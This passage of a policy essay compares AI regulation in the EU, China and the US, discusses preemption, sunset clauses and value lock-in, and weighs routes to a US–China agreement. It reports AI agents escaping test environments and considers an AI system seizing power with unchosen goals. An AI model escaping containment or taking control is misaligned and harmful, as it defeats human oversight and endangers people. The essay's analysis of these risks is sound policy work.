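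The Digital Omnibus package postpones the high-risk rules. The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates, partly because they depended less on the delayed technical standards. Companies could instead follow a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with industry and other groups. The code was also late, but by about two months. Most leading Western developers signed it in 2025, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

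In the United States, voluntary promises came first and legislators later turned some of them into law. The European code is voluntary too, but companies sign it to show that they comply with existing legal duties. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties, so it gains less by staying out.

The general-purpose rules exist partly because the Act took so long to pass. In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) writes that the popularity of generative AI in late 2022 largely blindsided European policymakers. They still had time to adapt the draft, but Schiff expects major updates to be harder now that the Act is law. The Act does leave some room for adjustment. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations face extra duties, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the Commission can also consider other measures, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered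 business users. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend a new definition.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect or restrict models and to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over their agents' escapes from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model's release but much weaker ones over testing, when these incidents happened.

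Europe's experience shows that a legislature can commit to later steps in advance and keep to at least some of them. It doesn't show that disclosure created support for stronger powers, because legislators approved both in the same vote.

### China's narrow rules

China first regulated particular uses of AI. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by the rules on synthetic media and generative AI that Neuillé describes, and by rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025. The first set created a register of algorithms, which officials reused for the later rules, a fairly clear case of an early rule making later ones easier to administer.

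China's narrow rules haven't led as easily to a general law. The government listed an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. Perhaps the narrow rules reduced the need for a general law by letting officials deal with each new problem separately. China's government faces no contested elections and little open lobbying against its bills, so its order of rules is weak evidence of what would pass in California.

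### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

Congress can interrupt the American sequence at any time. A federal floor sets a minimum standard that every state must meet but can exceed, while a federal ceiling stops states from going further than the federal standard.

If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 with the same requirements as SB 53 and let states set stricter ones, disclosure would extend to the whole country and Illinois could still begin its audits in January 2028. If the law permanently barred states from setting stricter requirements, it would cancel the audits before any had taken place. Even a three-year ban would delay them until mid-2030.

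A federal rule can hold policy back when it limits what states can require, as happened with cigarette warnings. South Dakota had considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on every packet. The federal rule that took effect in 1966 required only a statement that smoking "may be hazardous", and Bommasani and colleagues say this weaker regulation overrode stronger state efforts. Congress didn't require warnings that named particular diseases until 1984.

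Federal preemption can also raise the standard if the federal rules that come with it are strong enough. The Senate draft of September 2026 combined preemption with a power to block unsafe models, which no state has. Stan reported that companies could have challenged a decision in federal court. A supporter of strict rules might sensibly give up state audits in exchange for the power to block models, but not for a federal law that only copied SB 53.

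So far the federal government has mostly threatened preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also threatened some states' broadband funding and asked for a legislative proposal to preempt state laws.

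The executive order didn't stop states from passing AI laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act little more than a week later (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026), and Illinois and California passed their new laws in the following months. The executive order may have made New York more willing to copy a milder law that companies already accepted, but Hochul's stated objections were about the bill itself.

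The states may also have weakened the case for a federal law by passing similar laws. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard. Companies that can comply with all three in much the same way have less need for Congress to replace them. Illinois's audits restore some of the pressure for a federal law, because they are a real difference between the states.

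### Did disclosure lead to audits?

The order of the laws has two possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The dates alone might suggest that disclosure leads to audits and that audits will lead to powers over releases. Or the steps may merely be successive, in which case the same proposals would have been around from the start, and each would have passed when a governor or a majority happened to accept it.

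| Question | If disclosure made audits possible | If audits merely came later | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did a legislature first vote for audits? | After a disclosure law | Possibly before one | Before, in SB 1047 |
| Which state required them first? | One with experience of disclosure | Any state | Illinois, which had none |
| What did legislators know? | What the reports had revealed | Arguments already in circulation | California's first public summary of incidents wasn't due until 2027 |
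| What do the auditors check? | Published safety plans | Possibly something else | Published safety plans |
| Did companies' views change? | Yes, after they had complied | Not because of disclosure | OpenAI's did, for unclear reasons |

The first three rows are evidence against the idea that governments learned from disclosure and then decided they needed audits. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require audits, and New York's did the same in 2025. In 2026, for the first time, a governor kept the audit requirement and signed the bill into law.

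The fourth row is the best evidence for the hypothesis. Illinois's audits depend on companies having written plans, which two larger states already required. Legislators could therefore add an audit to familiar duties, which may help to explain the lopsided votes. But Illinois enacted its own requirement for such plans in the same law, so it relied more on other states' drafting than on its own earlier policy. Disclosure probably made audits cheaper and less controversial, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for a legislature to require them.

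OpenAI's change of position fits either explanation. It may have found the disclosure rules easy to comply with, or it may have expected regulation anyway and preferred a version it could influence. By September 2026, the hacking incidents had also embarrassed the company.

So far there is almost no evidence for the last step, from audits to powers over releases. California's and New York's legislatures both voted to ban unreasonably risky releases, but neither ban took effect. The European Union gave the Commission its powers without waiting for audit results, and senators were discussing a blocking power more than a year before Illinois's first audit was due. Illinois's audits can't produce findings before 2028. If they find companies breaking their own safety plans, and legislators use those findings to win votes for a power over releases, that would be much better evidence that audits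 lead to such powers.

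## Policies that are reversed and policies that cannot be

Illinois's audits will be useful only if the law that requires them still exists in 2028. A policy for frontier AI may have to work for decades, long after the events that produced it are out of the news. It also has to stay open to correction, because legislators in 2026 will get some things wrong. These aims conflict because whatever makes a rule hard to repeal usually does so whether the rule is good or bad.

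### The executive order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, the most ambitious American AI policy of 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. According to the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, he described it as the "most sweeping actions ever taken" to protect Americans from AI's potential risks.

As the Institute for Law & AI explains, an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and not a law. Biden therefore needed an existing statute to impose duties on companies. He used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president steer industry for national defence and require companies to provide information.

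The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the department set its own definition, the developers' duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

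The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reports routine (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau of any large training run or cluster it planned for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Winter and Bullock's estimate of an email every few months is much lower, probably because it leaves out the follow-up questions.

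Public comments on the proposed reporting rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. He revoked another AI order that July, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

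Biden's order was easy to revoke because a president can revoke an executive order with a signature. If the bureau had finished its rule, the new administration would normally have had to propose a repeal, take comments and give reasons that a court could review. Even that protection would have been weak, since Congress can cancel recently finished rules by a simple majority with the president's agreement. Repealing a statute would have required a new act of Congress. But Biden could issue an order without Congress, and a statute with the same content might never have passed.

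Parts of the policy survived. California and New York put the same 10^26 figure into their own laws, and the federal testing centre continued under new names. In June 2026, Trump signed an order of his own that lets agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release if the developer agrees. Senator Mark Warner welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

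Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks and another White House official pushed for wording to rule out mandatory licences. The resulting sentence in the order says that the section doesn't authorise them. A later president could remove that sentence as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Which reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He concentrated on reforms that helped the general public but hurt organised interests, which had good reason to undo them. He found that reforms lasted when they dismantled the institutions behind the old policy and when companies made large investments that depended on the new one.

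After the 1978 airline deregulation law, Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, new airlines entered the market, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around hubs. By the mid-1980s there was little industry support for restoring the agency. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the congressional tax committees could still grant new ones, and they did. A 1996 law was meant to phase out farm subsidies tied to crop prices. When prices fell two years later, Congress sent farmers emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back price-linked support.

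Whether a policy lasts also depends on who holds power. Berry, Burden and Howell tracked federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. They found in *After Enactment* (2010) that a programme was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had moved away from what it was when the programme was created.

Biden's order had almost none of the protections Patashnik describes. It didn't close any old institution, and the dozen or so companies answering its survey had no reason to defend it. California's SB 53 is in a slightly better position, because developers have written safety frameworks and hired people to maintain them. Such investment doesn't guarantee that a law will survive, though. Congress cut back the Inflation Reduction Act even after companies had invested in response to it.

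Patashnik studied only a few cases, all American, and he chose them knowing how they had turned out so far. One of his successes, the market in permits to emit the pollution that causes acid rain, had nearly collapsed by 2012, after a court ruling and new regulations made the permits almost worthless. A policy can also last without being good. Farm subsidies, for example, have survived since the 1930s partly because their recipients are so well organised.

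### Attention in a simulated race

Few governments have regulated frontier AI for long enough to show whether their attention to it lasts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers substitute evidence from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a simulation exercise the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The game usually has 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and two are technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, each team may take two policy actions of any kind and must decide which AI research to pursue, some of it in secret. The teams move without seeing each other's choices, and a facilitator then works out what happened, often by rolling dice. An American presidential election takes place every second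 turn. If a team builds transformative AI, another roll helps decide whether it is safe.

Players usually showed no sign of realising that their early choices would limit how they could govern the most powerful AI later. Sometimes a government took strong early action on safety, then turned to other goals. The facilitators suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way and return to safety only after a warning shot.

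"Most of the time" and "sometimes" are the facilitators' impressions, not counts, and they had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study. Some of the drift may come from the rules, because a team with two actions a turn has to neglect something. The designers also set up the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't plan ahead. The game has no civil service, whereas a real agency can keep working after its minister loses interest, as Downs expected.

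The players probably didn't overlook path dependence out of ignorance, since at least 39 of the games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to. The games are therefore decent evidence that informed people under time pressure overlook it, but not of how often a government would.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that agreements in their games usually suffered when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The same thing happened to Biden's order six months after the last game. The game result, however, mostly reflects what players expected of a Republican president.

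### How AI could make an arrangement permanent

Some researchers worry more about policies that nobody can reverse. Until now, even the most secure regimes have eventually changed or fallen. Rulers die, their successors want different things, officials reinterpret old instructions, soldiers refuse orders, and rivals grow stronger.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. He calls the result value lock-in, meaning that one set of values persists for an extremely long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how it might work in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They assume AI that can do essentially any mental work a person can, and argue that lock-in would then be possible, not that it would be likely or good. Their argument has roughly four steps:

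1. An institution stores its goals digitally, in many copies, and uses the copies to correct errors.
2. It also stores AI systems that understand what the founders meant, and consults them when a new situation arises. If one of these systems drifts, the institution restores it from an earlier copy.
3. Other AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution no longer depends on people who might die, retire or refuse.
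4. If the institution starts with the support of most of the world's economic and military power, no rival can remove it. Copies in distant places protect it from natural disasters.

Suppose each copy of a founding document has a 1 percent chance of corruption every year. A single copy then has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a century intact. If an institution instead keeps five copies and restores all of them to the majority version each year, this fails only if three or more copies are corrupted in the same year. The chance of that happening over a century is about 0.1 percent. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it does not cover a mistake in the original or an attack on all five at once.

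The later steps are much more doubtful. Nobody can yet make a very capable AI system reliably pursue a chosen goal, which weakens the case for expecting deliberate lock-in. But if such a system took power with goals nobody had chosen, those goals might become permanent. The fourth step needs one dominant power or an agreement among the strongest ones, and a world of several rivals might stay unsettled. People who could entrench their values might also decide not to, as most drafters of constitutions include a way to amend them.

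Storing an old principle perfectly also doesn't settle what it means in a situation its writers never imagined. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the institution ask its stored interpreters. But two identical copies of a judge might reach different conclusions if they heard the arguments in different orders, and someone would have to choose between them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, a claim nobody can test. For policy, fifty years would be bad enough, and the third step alone might make it last that long. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and their coup collapsed partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. A future government whose soldiers were obedient machines wouldn't face such a refusal.

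### Acting early or deciding late

People who take lock-in seriously disagree about timing. Some want early rules on how governments, armies and companies may use AI, because whoever holds power when AI becomes capable enough could set the terms for everyone else. For example, if a legislature tries to limit an AI police force that the president already controls, it may have no way to enforce the limit.

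Others worry that permanent rules written now would preserve the mistakes of 2026. The United States Constitution illustrates the risk. Its drafters barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause before the same date. Congress could ban the trade from 1 January 1808 because the protection had an end date. Otherwise, the ban would have needed an amendment. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord would like humanity to spend a long time reflecting before it makes any irreversible choice.

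Governments can often act early without making permanent commitments. A ten-year limit on AI weapons would be early and temporary, while a permanent world constitution could wait. These aims conflict when keeping the future open requires a powerful institution. An international body that could prevent anyone from building a dominant AI system, for example, might itself become impossible to remove. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, since society may have to entrench some institutions to stop anyone from entrenching their values. But if governments postpone every large decision while development continues, whoever builds the system first may decide for them.

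One useful check on any proposal is whether people elected in ten years could undo it, and whether they would still control the officials, money and machines needed to do so.

### Tools for lasting and for changing

| Tool | Protection against hasty reversal | Protection against a lasting mistake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Very little | Strong, since one signature ends it | The next president |
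| Statute | Fairly strong | Moderate | Gridlock can preserve errors |
| Independent funding | Protects an agency from yearly budget fights | Little | A new statute can still cut it |
| Supermajority rule | Strong | Very little | A minority can block repairs |
| Delegated definition | Keeps a rule relevant | Good for technical errors | A hostile official can empty the rule |
| Review clause | Good, since the rule continues | Moderate | Legislators can ignore the review |
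| Sunset clause | Little | Strong | Good rules can expire |

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reconsider the law.

Biden's order shows why a delegated definition helps. It set the networking speed for a covered cluster at 100 gigabits per second and told the Commerce Department to update its technical conditions regularly. Within a year, a Commerce bureau had proposed raising the speed to 300, without any action by a president or legislature. But an official who disliked the rule could have used the same power to set the figure so high that the rule covered nobody. Paz (*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, 2025) argues more generally that regulators should treat rules as interventions to monitor and revise, because companies change their behaviour in response. That favours delegation and reviews over fixed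 definitions.

Independent funding has limits too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress doesn't vote on its funding every year. But in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could receive by almost half.

Supermajority rules suit a few basic limits better than they suit technical limits. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the democratic order. A ban on using AI to cancel elections might be worth entrenching in a similar way, but a compute threshold that needed a two-thirds vote to change would be useless within a few years.

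### A sunset clause can kill a good rule

The Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting requirement, has had a sunset clause since 1950. Congress has renewed it dozens of times, sometimes changing little except the expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act*.

Most powers under the Defense Production Act expire unless the law's defenders win a fresh vote every few years, which in principle protects the country from a bad use of the law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have nevertheless turned it into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. If he is right, dozens of deadlines didn't keep the law to its original purpose. Deadlines do at least create occasions for reform. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes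 a bill to revise the law in a year when most of its powers were again due to expire.

A sunset clause can also stop a useful rule without anyone voting against it. The Defense Production Act's main powers expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't extend them until November, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In the meantime, agencies couldn't issue new contracts that gave government orders priority, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The power to demand information isn't among the four sections that Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists as permanent.

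If Biden's order had survived and the reporting rule had taken effect, companies would have owed a quarterly notification on 15 October 2025, in the middle of the lapse. A company that didn't want to disclose a training run could have argued that the government had no authority to ask. Its lobbyists would have needed only enough delay to get past the date, rather than a majority for repeal.

A rough calculation shows when a sunset is worth that risk. Suppose that keeping a good rule for another five years brings 100 units of benefit, and keeping a bad one does 60 units of harm. The numbers below are invented, but they reflect the assumption that Congress often fails to act at all.

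| | Good rule survives | Bad rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| No sunset | 90% | 80% |
| Sunset | 60% | 30% |

If the rule has a 70 percent chance of being good, its expected value without a sunset is

0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.8 × 60 = 48.6

With a sunset it is

0.7 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 60 = 36.6

The sunset avoids some harm from a bad rule but loses more of the benefit of a good one. On these numbers, it is worth having only if the rule is more likely to be bad than good. Even with a 70 percent chance that the rule is good, the sunset would be worth having if Congress renewed good rules more than about 77 percent of the time.

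Sunsets suit drastic or poorly understood measures, such as an emergency halt to training, while review clauses suit incident reporting. The advantage goes to whoever benefits when Congress does nothing. Under a three-year limit on preemption, for example, the companies that want state laws overridden would have to win another vote.

Legislators can reduce the danger by guaranteeing a vote before the deadline, so that a committee chair can't let a law expire. They can also give different parts of the law different lifetimes. An agency's power to block a model's release might end after five years unless Congress renewed it, while the duty to report incidents continued. Congress would then still have evidence if it wanted to restore the power.

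## The order of steps towards an international agreement

A national government can repeal a bad law and punish a company that breaks a good one, but no authority has these powers over states. A country joins an agreement only if it wants to and can usually leave, so each step has to suit every important member at the time. If a sequence stops halfway, one country may be limiting its AI development while its rival isn't.

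Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China had to pause, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. Suppose the leader is L months ahead at full speed, and a and c are the speeds of the leader and the rival as shares of full speed. The lead then lasts

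T = L / (c − a)

months. With a six-month lead and a rival at full speed, a complete stop is affordable for six months and half speed for twelve. If the rival also drops to half speed, the lead never runs out. The formula is crude, but it shows why each government cares so much about what the other does first.

### A few committed states or everyone

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for starting with the few states that want deep cooperation and admitting others gradually. An agreement that includes everyone from the start tends to be shallow, because reluctant members help write it.

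Suppose five states want rules with a strictness of 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If all five negotiate and each has a veto, they will agree on 20. If the two states that want the strictest rules begin alone, they will agree on 80. The state that wanted 60 may later accept 80 because it would lose trade or influence by staying out. The European Union grew somewhat like this. It began with six countries in the 1950s, and newcomers had to accept most of the existing rules.

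Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that wide membership makes an agreement shallow mainly when every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different duties, reluctant states can join without weakening the other members' commitments.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that the states keenest on an agreement may not be the ones developing frontier systems. A strict treaty between Norway and Uruguay, for example, would have almost no effect on frontier development. States outside an agreement may also benefit from members' restraint, because it lets them catch up. A small group therefore has to include the leading developers or be able to slow those it leaves out.

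Scher and colleagues choose the United States and China as the founding members. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would not stop at the coalition's borders. That is a good argument against making the coalition the final arrangement, but a weaker one against starting with it.

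### A framework before limits

Governments can also start with an agreement to cooperate and leave binding limits for later. The best-known success of this approach is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to share research and cooperate, but set no limits on the chemicals that deplete ozone. Two months later, British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to phase those chemicals out.

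The protocol made later steps easier. A two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts on chemicals it already covered, and the decision bound all members without new ratification. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, money from a special fund, which is the sort of varied obligation Gilligan had in mind.

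Governments used the same order for climate change and did much worse. The framework convention of 1992 set no binding national cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did, but only for developed countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments went back to letting each country choose its own target. By 2023, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

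A framework doesn't lead to strict limits by itself. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits from 1986 and could sell the substitutes. By contrast, almost every industry used fossil fuels, and nobody had a cheap replacement.

Frontier AI falls somewhere between the two cases. It has few producers, as CFCs did, and countries could refuse to sell chips to states outside an agreement. But the most capable models have no substitute and, unlike refrigerants, have military value that gives governments a reason to keep them.

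There is already a framework treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It commits its members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the European Union have signed it, but China has not, and the convention sets no limits on training. Its members could later add a protocol on frontier models, though China's absence would make it a poor forum for negotiating one.

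### Verification before limits, or limits first

Verification means checking that other parties are doing what they promised. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives examples for AI, such as confirming how large a training run was or whether a developer ran certain safety tests, without exposing the developer's secrets.

A state that leads in AI can tolerate some delay in detecting a rival's cheating, but a state with no lead can tolerate less. If two rivals agree to develop AI at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed, the other loses half a month of its lead every month, so a six-month lead is gone after a year. If inspectors need eighteen months to detect the cheating, the honest state is already behind when they do.

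Nuclear negotiators tried several orders.

| Agreement | What it limited | How states could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests anywhere except underground | Detectors outside the other country | Testing moved underground |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union kept a large secret programme |
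| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismometers, then measurements at the test sites | It entered into force only in 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors in each other's countries | The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 |

In 1963 the two superpowers couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban on underground tests would need, so they banned the tests they could detect from a distance. In 1972 they again limited what they could verify, since satellites could count missile silos but couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried. These limits were possible because the two countries could verify them, but they also pushed the competition towards whatever remained unlimited.

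A limit on large data centres might likewise push developers to get more capability out of each chip, much as missile designers fitted more warheads onto each missile. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city, but they can't see a better training method. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as computing power. Even so, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that strict governance of even one part of the AI value chain can be useful.

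The Threshold Test Ban shows that states can agree on a limit before they trust the methods for verifying it. The United States and the Soviet Union said they would respect the limit from 1976, but American officials suspected Soviet cheating, partly because they overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site. Better measurements helped settle the dispute, and the treaty entered into force two years later. An AI agreement with weak verification could produce similar false alarms, and because AI develops much faster, states might not wait as long for better measurements.

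Several proposals for AI would therefore begin with verification. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that the right tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The think tank IFP wants the United States to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification. IFP was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to build the means to pace automated AI research.

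Preparing verification takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to a limit. But a government that doesn't want limits can always say that the tools aren't ready. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that wouldn't wait for perfect tools. It would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and use tamper-resistant devices later if engineers can develop them.

### The draft agreement

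The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York, and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Barnett's analysis assumes these restrictions. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and major amendments would need the council's consensus. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons.

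Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist, and describe six stages that might lead there:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
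3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, while governments prepare for its effects on jobs and power.
6. Countries build it safely.

This path is presented as hypothetical, not as a recommendation. Failure in the early stages does little harm. If the leaders can't agree on a declaration, neither has given up any capability. But if the tests of chip monitoring fail, years will have passed and neither side will have a good reason to accept the limits.

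Delay matters because compute thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in a little over four years anyone could train, without approval or monitoring, a model that needs 10^24 operations today. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. The superpowers took 24 years to get from their first hotline, in 1963, to the INF Treaty. A staged plan for AI would have to move several times faster, or restrict research long before the final agreement.

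The draft's other weak point is withdrawal. A state could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could take "protective actions" against it, starting with sanctions and possibly going further. This might work on a small country, but the United States or China could refuse, and trying to force either one could start a war. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions didn't make it stop. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's clusters, but a state would have to trust its rival a great deal to install one.

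### Domestic rules first

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, starts with national laws. In its first phase, countries would immediately adopt licensing and other rules meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. The second phase would create international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing those rules. Scientists would work towards transformative AI under human control only after these two phases.

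Under this order, each country would already have a regulator, and negotiators could connect existing rules instead of inventing new ones. But if the international phase failed, the countries that acted first would be restraining themselves alone, and with a six-month lead they couldn't do so for long. They could reduce this risk by making their strictest rules conditional on similar rules elsewhere, though every country might then wait for another to start.

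### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also proposed three steps, which governments and companies don't have to take strictly in order. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has since done with METR. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

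Evaluators come first because without them nobody can confirm that a company has slowed down. If democratic governments don't back the limits, they remain voluntary promises by companies. If China refuses to take part, democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) identifies this constraint as central to the essay.

Export controls are supposed to loosen that limit. Newsweek quotes Amodei saying he wants to control chip exports, crack down on distillation and improve laboratory security to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing in democracies". Suppose democracies have a twelve-month lead and develop at half speed. If China continues at full speed, the lead lasts two years, and safety researchers gain twelve extra months before models reach a given level. If controls hold China to three quarters of full speed, the lead lasts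 four years and researchers gain twenty-four months. If too many chips reach China despite the controls, democracies have to speed up again or fall behind.

Amodei's view of a pause is less clear. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he wrote on 6 December that the United States should pause only if China did too, and that the chance of this was "very low" but worth pursuing. He thought a global pause could give researchers an extra year or two. The two statements are compatible if he objects mainly to a unilateral pause, but the November essay also gave AI's benefits as a reason not to stop.

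He considers a slowdown more realistic. Democracies would constrain China through controls and better security, and China would slow its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. The prediction that China would slow itself is a guess about the party's fears, and the party could equally decide that falling behind threatens it more.

Some Chinese observers doubt Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic called for a slowdown days after it reportedly filed to go public. The timing proves little, but Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, so Beijing has an obvious reason to discount the company's advice.

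### The talks in December 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the Trump administration agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

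During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match almost word for word apart from the White House's new name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

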